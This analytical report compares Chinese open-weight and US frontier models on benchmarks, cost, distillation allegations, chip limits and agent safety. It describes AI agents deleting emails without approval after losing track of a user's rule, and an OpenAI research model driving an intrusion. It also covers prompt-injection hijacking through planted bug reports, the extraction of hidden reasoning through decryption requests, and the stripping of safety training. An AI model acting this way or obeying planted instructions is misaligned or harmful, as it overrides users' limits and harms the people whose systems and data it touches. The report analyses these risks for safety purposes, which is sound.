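| Model | Earlier score | Later score |
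|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 57 (July) | 44 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52 (August) | 20 (November) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 (October) | 47 (late November) |

K3's earlier score comes from *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* and its later one from Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max)*. In August, Willison (2026) recorded a score of 52 for Qwen3.8-27B, one point below GLM-5.2. By 5 November, Artificial Analysis (2026) had moved to version 5 and scored the same model at 20. The new version seems to spread the models' scores further apart, which would widen the gap even if no lab had released anything.

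The US labs had also improved. The leading score rose by about seven points on an index that had become harder for the Chinese models in the table. Separating the two effects would require the October leader's score on version 5. Tom's Hardware says Chinese models fell slightly further behind on added tests such as Omniscience, which measures how often a model makes things up. But Omniscience was already in the August version, so it can't be the main reason unless Artificial Analysis changed its weight or its questions.

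### What a task costs

Models use different numbers of tokens for the same task, so CAISI compared the cost of whole tasks rather than the price per token. It compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only US model it found with similar ability and prices. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

Agents benefit from V4 Pro's low price for cached input, which is text they resend after the service has already processed it. In May, DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens of new input, $0.0145 for cached input and $3.48 for output. The prices for GPT-5.4 mini were $0.75, $0.075 and $4.50. A task that used 200,000 tokens of new input, 10 million of cached input and 50,000 of output would cost about $0.67 with V4 Pro and $1.13 with GPT-5.4 mini.

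CAISI's cost comparison counted only tasks that both models solved, and it excluded PortBench because the method couldn't handle partial scores. The comparison is therefore of limited use for estimating the cost of long coding work, where failed attempts account for much of the spending. An agent that costs $0.30 per attempt and succeeds one time in five costs $1.50 per success, not including the cost of checking its work.

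In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) published the average cost of a task in its index:

| Model | Cost per task |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.04 |
| GLM-5.2 | $0.32 |
| Kimi K3 | $0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $1.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $1.80 |

DeepSeek's model was far cheaper than the others, but K3 cost nearly as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, up from $4 for K2.6. Z.ai's models also became more expensive, with GLM-5.3 costing $0.68 per task in August. Hindustan Times reported that GLM-5.2 cost more than competing models from Anthropic and OpenAI on one software engineering benchmark because it used so many tokens.

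The extra tokens also take time. In AA-Briefcase, a test run by Artificial Analysis, K3 averaged 83 turns and 56.4 minutes per task, about two and a half times as long as Claude Fable 5. Artificial Analysis attributes this to the number of turns, the longer output and the speed of Moonshot's service. A company could shorten the wait by running the weights on faster hardware, but the model would still take as many turns.

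### Why the published gaps differ

The best-known estimates range from 3% to nine months. They measure different things, on different dates and with different models.

In October 2026, Mint reported the smallest gap. Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea found that Chinese models trailed US ones by 3% on benchmark scores, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. His figure matches the results on LiveBench, a public benchmark where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and an Anthropic model scored 83.4. The LiveBench gap is a difference in points on one test and can't be converted into months without knowing when a US model first scored 81.1.

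In May, Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Its earlier estimate was three months. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 on Epoch's index of hacking ability, though Tom's Hardware presents this as a gap in general intelligence. Because the May and October figures come from different indexes, they don't show that the overall lag grew.

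| Published gap | Source and date (2026) | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Bloomberg Intelligence, October | Difference in benchmark scores |
| 4 months | Epoch AI, May | Average lag of the best open-weight models on a general index |
| About 6 months | CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 compared with GPT-5.2 |
| 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 on an index of hacking ability |
| About 8 months | CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro compared with GPT-5 |
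| Up to 9 months | Tom's Hardware, November | A projection |

Estimates of the gap vary widely even for GLM-5.2 alone, so different dates and models can't explain all of the variation. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis index and finds that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier. CAISI's comparison gives a gap of about six months, and SimpleBench gives a year. In the blog post *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, thezvi estimates four to seven months and argues that open models are at most as good in practice as their benchmark scores suggest.

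A small difference in score can also change the lag in months a lot, because US progress comes in jumps. In Epoch's May data, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 that November. GLM-5.1 scored 149.9 in early April 2026, just below GPT-5, which puts it eight months behind. Kimi K2.6 came out two weeks later and scored 151.6, just above GPT-5, so it is compared with Gemini 3 Pro instead and its lag is only five months. The two Chinese models' scores differ by less than two points, which is within Epoch's margin of error. This suggests that Epoch's estimate of four months and CAISI's of eight are more consistent than they seem.

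Tom's Hardware forecasts a nine-month gap. It starts from Mozilla's September estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind, and assumes that tighter limits on chips and on copying US models' outputs will slow the Chinese labs. No test had measured a nine-month gap for the Chinese models released in the autumn.

For long coding tasks, the published results give only minimum lags. On PortBench, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored well below Opus 4.6, released that February, so it was more than four months behind. On RoadmapBench, V4 Pro resolved 18.3% of the tasks in OpenHands and Opus 4.6 resolved 32.2%, so V4 Pro was more than two months behind. The true lags could be much longer, because neither set of results includes the older US flagship models that would show when a US lab first reached those scores.

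## The dispute over distillation, and the limits set by chips

Tom's Hardware bases its nine-month forecast on two connected limits, one on copying US models and the other on chips. A lab that can't copy good examples of agents at work has to generate its own, which takes far more computing power.

### Copying an agent's work

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. With a coding agent, the most useful output is the full record of a job: the request, the reasoning before each action, every tool call and its result, and the final patch. For the spreadsheet repair, the record would include the edit that broke an older test, the error message and the correction, none of which would be visible from the finished patch alone.

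In the simplest method, the lab gives the student the record up to some point and adjusts its weights to make the teacher's next token more likely. Training minimises

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | everything before yₜ)

where each yₜ is a token the teacher wrote and p is the probability the student gave it. A token to which the student gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the total, and one at 0.9 adds only 0.11. The student reads the tool results but doesn't learn to predict them.

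A student trained on a teacher's outputs learns from every token, while reinforcement learning often provides one pass or fail for a whole attempt. Good examples also take fewer attempts to produce. A student that solves 5% of its tasks needs 20 attempts on average per success, while a teacher that solves 80% needs 1.25. The lab can run the tests on the teacher's patches and discard the ones that fail. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes two other uses for the teacher, which are writing tens of thousands of new tasks for reinforcement learning and grading the student's answers against written criteria.

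Copying leaves a student poorly prepared for mistakes the teacher doesn't make, because the records mostly cover situations the teacher gets into. If the student has a 0.1% chance of leaving the teacher's path at each step and never returns, it will spend an average of about 5 steps off the path in a 100-step task, but about 41 in a 300-step task. This should be worse on unfamiliar tasks, where the student leaves the path sooner. Alibaba saw a related limit when it trained on its own older model's records, which helped much less in harnesses other than the one that produced them.

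Reinforcement learning lets the student model practise recovering from its own mistakes. A lab would therefore gain most from using both methods, starting with distillation to raise the success rate.

### What the US companies and agencies allege

OpenAI made its accusation in a memo to a US House committee on 12 February 2026. TechInformed quotes it as accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of US labs. Anthropic followed on 23 February with figures for three labs, which it said had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it published a longer report that named at least seven labs, including Xiaomi and SenseTime. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the September volumes:

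| Lab | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, June and July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Accused again |

If an exchange is one request and one reply, a repair with a hundred tool calls takes about a hundred exchanges. Alibaba's alleged total would then equal about 1.5 million repairs, and DeepSeek's February total only 1,500. Even 1,500 could be useful, since 239 long records were enough to improve GLM-4.6. But Anthropic says some of DeepSeek's requests were unrelated to coding, such as rewriting answers to politically sensitive questions so that they would pass Chinese censorship.

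Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the labs went through resellers that spread requests over thousands of accounts. It says it linked the accounts to the labs using internet addresses, payment patterns and request metadata, and that the metadata in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. It also says nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The claims are specific, but outsiders can't check the attribution because the February post describes the metadata without including it. Anthropic also competes with these labs and supports export controls on chips.

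The September allegations are the most relevant to agents. Infobae reports that DeepSeek allegedly picked out users who had connected its models to tools such as Claude Code and secretly forwarded their requests to Anthropic's Claude Opus. These tools run commands on the user's machine and send the results with the next request, so a company forwarding the requests would see the whole record of a real programming job. Anthropic says Moonshot similarly forwarded about 300,000 customer requests in ten days. A Reuters report carried by WDEZ adds that some of these conversations contained sensitive information and that the labs allegedly used Claude's replies as training data.

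Alibaba allegedly added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning, then used the results to fine-tune Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in a June letter to two US senators, putting the company's exchanges with Claude from April to June at 28.8 million.

The US government made its own accusation on 8 September, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies accused the companies of extracting billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) says the most serious accusations concern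 DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

The agencies also called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. The volume of tokens can't establish that. Alibaba trained Qwen3-Coder-Next on trillions of tokens after pre-training, most of them ordinary text and code. But the final stages of training use much less text, so a few billion tokens of good agent records could matter a great deal.

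OpenAI published its most detailed case on 30 September. US companies usually hide their models' reasoning by sending it to the customer as an encrypted block, which the customer's software returns with the next request. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, the campaign's operators moved such blocks into new conversations and asked a model to decrypt them. OpenAI counted 16,000 extraction requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and called them "not necessarily successful". Independent researchers had shown that the method worked on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google until the companies blocked it.

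OpenAI linked the core of the distillation campaign to people associated with Moonshot. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link.

### The denials, and what the labs say they did

Moonshot told China's National Business Daily in July that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. China's embassy in Washington had called similar White House claims "pure slander" in April, PC Gamer reports. In September, Beijing said that many AI companies use distillation and accused the US of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to The Korea Times. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the paper that the allegations were still contested.

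The labs' published training methods, such as Alibaba's software tasks with automatic tests, are a better defence than these statements. The team at Snowflake improved a small Qwen model using test results alone, which shows that reinforcement learning can work well without a US model as the teacher. But the Qwen model may already have learned from US models' outputs when Alibaba trained it.

Moonshot's denial is also narrower than it sounds. An original architecture makes a model cheaper to train or better at using long texts, but it is little evidence of where the examples in the model's final training came from, so both explanations can be true of the same model. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* mentions a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job adverts, which concluded that Chinese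 models train on US models' answers. That would support the claim that the practice is common, but it wouldn't measure how much any model gained from it.

### What could separate the explanations

A copied skill should transfer less well to unpublished tasks, so low scores on them could be a sign of distillation. GLM-5.2 did poorly on the secret PortBench, but so did GPT-5.4 mini, a US model. Narrow training on repairs would also weaken transfer, whether the repairs came from Claude or from a lab's own pipeline.

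Style is weak evidence too. A student model can pick up its teacher's phrases, or even call itself by the teacher's name, but a model trained on the public web may do the same, because the web now contains so much text from US models. A planted pattern would be much stronger evidence. If a US company gave suspected accounts an unusual but harmless way of solving some task, and a Chinese model later solved it the same way, coincidence would be unlikely. Outsiders could repeat the check if the Chinese model's weights were open. None of the US companies has published such a result.

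The timing of the campaign OpenAI described counts against the possibility, raised in Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, that it helped to train Kimi K3. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, more than a week before the large spikes in activity, and there was little activity before them. Any reasoning the operators extracted in late July could only have helped a later model, such as K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's figures for Moonshot fit K3's timing better because they start in May.

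The most informative evidence is how a lab progresses after it loses access to US models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report from 26 November, says that Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. One source attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. Another said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, and that it had begun to distil from Google's and Meta's models instead. If that is right, Moonshot valued distillation enough to look for other models to distil from, and it hasn't lost access to US models altogether.

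This evidence comes from anonymous sources, and there are other possible reasons for the delay. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as Z.ai's existing base model, and a larger model takes longer to train. Progress also continued, with Moonshot releasing K3.1 Pro in October and Z.ai releasing GLM-5.4, which uses the existing base, on 23 November.

### Does distillation explain Kimi K3's weak exploit results?

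Kimi K3 scored less than half as much as the best US models on a government test of writing exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Anthropic's filters may explain the gap. The filters block advanced hacking requests, so examples copied from Claude would contain plenty of ordinary programming but very little hacking. A model trained on them would be good at programming but poor at hacking.

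One of Anthropic's allegations supports part of this. Infobae reports that Z.ai first tried to extract the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, but found its defences too hard to get past and turned to the older Opus 4.6. So the filters seem to limit what a lab can copy. But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made his claim about a different lab, saying that Moonshot distilled Fable. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions only one distillation case involving a model of Fable's class. If that case is Z.ai's, the report doesn't support Kratsios's claim, though it covers only selected cases.

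A lab could get the same results without copying anything. The training tasks that Chinese labs describe mostly involve fixing code and adding features, which won't necessarily teach a model to attack a web browser. The testers also turned off the US models' outer safeguards, so the comparison shows skills that US labs developed but don't sell to the public.

The hacking gap may not need a special explanation. UK AISI had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind on hacking, and The Decoder says K3's results fit that estimate. Most estimates of the general gap are similar. On a very hard test, a lag of that size can produce a large difference in scores.

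### Why generating attempts takes so many chips

Distillation saves chips because the teacher model's owner has already done the search for successful attempts. A lab without a teacher has to find them by trial and error. GLM-5.3 used about 75,000 tokens per task on Z.ai's private coding test, so a group of eight attempts at that length takes 600,000 tokens. If 5% of attempts succeed, only about a third of the groups contain a success, and the lab has to generate about 1.8 million tokens for each group that does. With a teacher that solves 80% of the tasks, the lab would need only about 94,000 tokens to get one successful attempt.

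Generating text also uses chips inefficiently. In ordinary training, a chip can process all the tokens of a document at once, but an agent generates them one at a time, and for each one the chip must fetch the weights it needs from memory. Servers run many attempts together so that they can share these fetches, but the chips must also read a separate, growing cache for each attempt, and they sit idle while tests run.

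In the newsletter ChinaTalk, Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, cites SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training's share of the computing used by OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about 5% in early 2024 to a projected 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share fell from 67% to 7%. The figures cover all post-training at two US companies, but they show why a shortage of chips now affects post-training as well as model size.

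### Renting chips abroad

Nvidia has needed a US licence to ship its H100 chips to China since 2022. Chinese labs got around this by renting the chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for such rentals too, if the data centre provides more than the equivalent of about 750 H100s.

That threshold is low for pre-training, as a rough calculation shows. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so a model with 104 billion active parameters, like K3.1 Pro, would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations for an assumed 20 trillion tokens. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might achieve 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 750 H100s would take about 16 months. Such a limit would restrict generating attempts less, because attempts don't need to exchange data and a lab can spread them over smaller sites.

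VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that operators already providing such services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and that the Commerce Department will decide case by case. The rule is therefore unlikely to be why GLM-5.5 missed its November date, although Tom's Hardware blames reduced access to chips. It is more likely to affect upcoming releases, and one of Reuters' sources said the rule could delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

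Moonshot is more exposed, because it rents computing power for training and prefers to rent abroad. The Business Times reports that the company expects the gap between major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas access. That would put Kimi K4 around the middle of 2027. Moonshot has been looking for capacity in Europe and reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Nvidia has told its manufacturers to stop shipping servers to four South-east Asian countries, where Tom's Hardware reports there is now spare capacity.

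### Training on Chinese chips

Labs that can't rent Nvidia chips will depend more on Huawei's Ascend line. Huawei's planned Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, Tom's Hardware reports, compared with 35 to 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. The gap in memory speed is smaller, with 4 terabytes a second for the 950DT and about 20 for Rubin. Generating attempts depends heavily on memory speed, so Chinese chips should be less of a handicap there than in pre-training.

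Two announcements from October suggest that Chinese chips can handle at least some agent training. iFlytek, a Chinese company known for speech recognition, released Spark-X2.6, a model with 293 billion parameters. The state newspaper Global Times (2026) quotes iFlytek's chairman as saying the company had overcome "the efficiency bottleneck of long-horizon task training on domestic chips". He gave no figures for speed, cost or failed runs. The announcement also mentions a 10,000-chip cluster, but that cluster serves the finished model to users, so it isn't evidence about training.

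The newspaper also cites Chinese reports that a team led by the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute had post-trained DeepSeek V4 Pro on Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. If accurate, the reports are relevant because post-training is the stage that matters most for agents. But the team started from DeepSeek's trained weights, and adapting a finished model can take a small fraction of the computing needed to produce it. Neither announcement shows that a lab can train a leading model on Chinese chips from start to finish.

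Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that China's chip industry still can't supply enough computing for training. He expects to learn in 2027 whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs. DeepSeek and Z.ai have already worked with Huawei on this, while Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on Nvidia chips abroad.

### Will the gap widen or close?

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects it to widen in the near term. He told VOA that blocking distillation would affect intermediate releases first, because those depend on post-training, while limits on remote computing would affect the large pre-training runs behind new flagship models. He also thinks the move to Chinese chips could later make the labs less vulnerable to US restrictions.

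Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap "narrow and fragile" in The Korea Times in September. Kimi K3's fall on the Artificial Analysis index, from third in July to ninth by September, shows how quickly the gap can change. The argument that it will close depends on Chinese labs continuing to learn from US models, directly or through published research, and on their methods getting more out of each chip. Lee points out that US labs use enormous amounts of computing power to advance the frontier, and that Chinese developers can then learn from the results. The reports of delays weaken this argument for the next six months or so, but less so for the longer term, since Moonshot seems to have found other teacher models and Chinese chips may improve.

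Qian argues that many people in the US misjudge the gap, whether it is growing or shrinking. Chinese models have stayed months behind on benchmarks, she writes, yet people keep saying that China is about to win because they count advantages that contribute little to the best models. China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, but electricity can't replace missing chips. Some well-known researchers have returned to China from the US, but 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at US institutions in 2019 were still at a US institution in 2025.

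Qian's argument is persuasive about electricity and talent, but a lab that stays six months behind a fast-moving leader is improving just as fast. Her main concern is how Americans use the comparison. People in Washington told her that the US should tighten export controls and block distillation so that it could get further ahead and then feel safe enough to slow down. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

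## Why longer autonomy makes weak safeguards more costly

A model six months behind the leaders can still work for hours on a company's systems, so the size of the gap doesn't settle how much its safeguards matter. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful acts. Developers train some of them into the model, and the services that host it add others, such as filters and monitoring. The argument that weak safeguards cost more as agents work alone for longer has six premises:

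1. An agent acts on its own output, while a chatbot's user can read a suggestion before acting on it.
2. An agent often holds credentials, such as a key that lets it change the project's code, and can reach the internet.
3. It takes hundreds or thousands of steps between human checks.
4. It reads text from strangers, including bug reports and web pages, and that text can contain instructions.
5. The skills that find and repair flaws in software also help to find and exploit them.
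6. Nobody can recall a model's weights once its developer has published them.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, agents' failures can do more harm than a chatbot's because people have fewer chances to intervene. Users can limit the harm by withholding credentials or keeping the agent in a sandbox, but they then have to do more of the work by hand.

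The skills needed to repair software and to attack it partly overlap. In a US government contest that Bengio and colleagues describe, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, an ability that would be as useful to an attacker as to a maintainer. But Kimi K3 was much closer to the best US models in coding tests than in writing exploits.

Only the premise about weights is specific to open models. The others apply equally to closed US agents.

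### Misuse, hijacking and unwanted action

Discussions of agent safety often merge three risks that have different causes and need different safeguards.

In misuse, the user intends to cause harm, for example by directing an agent to break into a network. The main safeguards are training the model to refuse and having the hosting service monitor for abuse.

In hijacking, the user is honest and a third party causes the harm. Someone could file a bug report on the spreadsheet library with a hidden line telling any agent that reads it to upload the developer's keys. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people tried to hijack 13 leading models, and each model was hijacked at least once. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. A poorly protected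 model is therefore exposed to attacks developed against better-protected ones.

In the remaining case, nobody wants the harm, but the agent does something its user didn't authorise. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to clean up an inbox but to get approval before deleting any email. The agent complies. After a lot of harmless conversation, the user asks it to continue but doesn't repeat the rule, and the agent starts deleting emails without approval.

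Shen and colleagues tested 103 situations of this kind. The table gives the share of cases in which the model finished the task but broke the rule:

| Model | Rule given earlier, short conversation | Rule given earlier, long conversation | Rule repeated, long conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 12.4% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.0% | 9.7% | 1.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.0% | 9.7% | 2.9% |
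| Qwen 3.6 | 5.8% | 9.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 8.9% | 0.2% |

The models could follow the rule when it was in the current request, so they failed because they lost track of it. The margins of error overlap, so the test doesn't show that Chinese models are worse at this than GPT-5.5. Compaction can make the problem worse. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, points out that a summary keeping only what the task seems to need can drop a safety rule that hasn't come up yet.

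The extreme form of unwanted action is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can't regain it without enormous losses, if at all. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about how likely this is. Loss of control would require a system that can undermine oversight, tends to do so, and operates in a setting that gives it the opportunity. An agent that deletes the wrong emails meets only the last of these conditions, if any.

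### How the risk grows with the length of a run

Suppose each step carries a chance q of a harmful action. The chance that a run of n steps contains at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Ordinary errors accumulate in the same way, but an agent can often undo a bad edit, and it can't undo the leak of a password. With q at 1 in 100,000 and n at 2,000, the chance is about 2%, or some 200 runs in 10,000. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured q for agents in general use. The table shows how many runs in 10,000 would contain a harmful action with this q and with one ten times higher:

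| Steps in the run | q = 1 in 100,000 | q = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 20 | 2 | 20 |
| 200 | 20 | 198 |
| 2,000 | 198 | 1,813 |

The weaker safeguard adds about one harmful run in every 10,000 single-step runs, which a company might never notice, but about 1,600 in every 10,000 runs of 2,000 steps.

Steps in a real run depend on one another, but Shen and colleagues prove that the formula still gives a minimum as long as the chance of a failure at each step, given that everything has gone safely so far, never falls below q. The formula fails if that chance shrinks fast enough. If it started at 1 in 100,000 and halved with every step, the total chance would stay below 2 in 100,000 however long the run lasted. Their own test suggests the chance grows instead, since the models broke more rules after long conversations. Hijackings may also come in clusters, because a single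 planted instruction in a popular package could reach thousands of runs on the same day.

An agent has as many chances to take a harmful action in a hundred runs of 20 steps as in one run of 2,000, but the action can go unnoticed for longer in the 2,000-step run. If a person checks the result when each run ends, a harmful action goes unnoticed for about 1,000 steps on average in the longer run, compared with about 10 in the shorter ones. In that time, the agent could build on the action, or a thief could use a stolen key.

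The expected harm from a run is roughly n × q × s, where s is the average severity of a harmful action, including the damage done before someone notices. Each safeguard changes a different part of this:

| Safeguard | Effect |
|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse harmful requests and ignore planted instructions | Lowers q |
| Checking each action with a separate program before it runs | Lowers the share of harmful actions that take effect |
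| Requiring human approval at intervals | Shortens the unchecked stretches |
| Limiting permissions, using a sandbox and keeping backups | Lowers s |

Shen and colleagues built a guard that acts on q in two ways. It copies any relevant earlier rule into the current request, and then a program with fixed rules checks each proposed action and repairs or blocks it if needed. With the guard in place, GPT-5.5 broke no rules in 515 runs, which is still consistent with a true failure rate of about 0.6%. The guard can also only enforce rules that someone has stated.

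Checking single steps can also miss a series of actions that are harmful only in combination. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a long-running model that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access. Moonshot or Z.ai could do the same on its own servers, but not for copies that others run from downloaded weights.

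The formula doesn't fit misuse, because the user is asking for the harmful action. A longer task then gives the model more chances to refuse. If an attack needs 50 harmful steps and the model has a 5% chance of refusing each one, only about 8% of attempts will finish without a refusal. But an attacker can go back to the step before a refusal and rephrase the request, and a model without safeguards won't refuse at all.

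### What a lagging model adds

Anyone who wants to misuse an agent may already have access to a better one. On this view, a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds to what existing models already allow. Moonshot used similar reasoning when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express.

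Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, shows that the answer depends on who the user is. If a lab withholds a model, a group may still get something equivalent by theft, distillation or buying access through resellers. Let λ be the yearly rate at which the group succeeds and u the usefulness of the model to it. After t years, releasing the weights adds on average

u × e^(−λt)

With Commey's illustrative rates, well-resourced attackers (λ = 0.95) gain 39% of the model's usefulness after one year, because many of them would have had a substitute anyway. Defenders (λ = 0.70) gain 50%, and opportunists with no other source gain almost 100%. Nobody has measured the real rates.

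So the objection is strongest for intelligence agencies and weakest for people with few resources. But few of those people could run the largest models themselves. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3.

Users of the better, closed models have to get past refusals and the provider's monitoring, but they can avoid both by switching to an open model with somewhat older skills. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open models lag the frontier by four to seven months in hacking. The institute warns that such a short lag leaves defenders less time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

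Small increases in risk also compound. If each release adds 5% to the existing risk, ten releases add 63%, even though each looked acceptable compared with the one before. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the size of these increases is still unclear.

The added risk of hijacking and unwanted action depends on which agent the company would otherwise have used. If a Chinese model is cheaper but easier to hijack than that agent, switching to it adds risk, even if more capable models exist. CAISI found that more capable models weren't consistently more resistant to hijacking, so a model's lower capability doesn't show that it is easier to hijack.

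### Safeguards that anyone can remove

Users can strip the safeguards from an open model, so how strong they were at first may seem not to matter. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Beijing group Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, confirms that a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training, and that an attacker can get the model itself to write them. Most people don't need to know how to strip a model, because one skilled team can do it and publish the result. Many such versions are already in circulation, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

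The objection is largely right about refusal training when users are determined to misuse a model. It applies less to removing dangerous material from the training data, because a user can't reactivate something the model never learned. Bengio and colleagues report that such filtering can resist harmful retraining ten times as well as defences added later. Filtering may work less well in agents than in chatbots, though. Tse and colleagues note that a filtered model can still use dangerous information it receives while running, and an agent with web access can look things up.

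Refusals also deter casual misuse, since many people who would type a harmful request won't go looking for a stripped model.

The objection fails for safeguards against hijacking and unwanted actions. A company that uses a coding agent on its own code wants it to ignore planted instructions and has no reason to remove that protection. The strength of the model's original protection therefore matters fully, and the company may even weaken it by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which further training on ordinary, harmless data eroded a model's safety training. If the developer later fixes a weakness, each company has to install the new version itself.

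### How open models help defenders

Open models let an organisation search its own code for flaws without sending it to anyone. The Indian Express reports that Moonshot cites this benefit for older software that gets little attention. Closed models can also refuse legitimate security work. When Hugging Face investigated an intrusion in July 2026, commercial models refused to analyse the attacker's commands, so its staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines instead. Commey points out that this was one case without a controlled comparison, so it doesn't show how often refusals delay defenders.

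Defenders benefit only once they have checked a repair and installed it. Some labs could give them a head start by sharing a model with selected defenders before publishing the weights. In Commey's model, the head start works if the defenders finish before attackers find a substitute and before the weights come out. If μ is the yearly rate at which defenders finish and τ is the length of the head start in years, the chance of this is

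μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

If repairs take three months on average (μ = 4 per year) and attackers find substitutes at Commey's rate of 0.95 per year, a six-month head start works 74% of the time and a twelve-day one works 12% of the time. Moonshot waited twelve days before publishing K3.1 Pro's weights, but this gave defenders no exclusive head start because the public could already buy access to the model.

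The benefit to defenders is therefore a good reason to publish some weights, but a weaker reason to publish them quickly. It also doesn't excuse poor resistance to hijacking, because defenders need models that resist hijacking as much as anyone does.

### Incidents at US labs

The gravest incidents of 2026, including the intrusion at Hugging Face, involved US labs' models. OpenAI's investigation identified one of its internal research models as the main driver of the intrusion, which happened during tests it ran with reduced safeguards, as Commey recounts. The model was closed, so serious harm didn't require open weights. The case supports the argument's premises about action, network access and long unchecked runs, but it counts against any version that treats Chinese models as the main danger.

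A lack of similar reports about Chinese models would be weak evidence that they are safe. OpenAI could investigate what its agents did because it had records of their actions. Tse and colleagues note that developers can't see what people do with downloaded weights, so similar events involving an open model might never be discovered or traced to the model.

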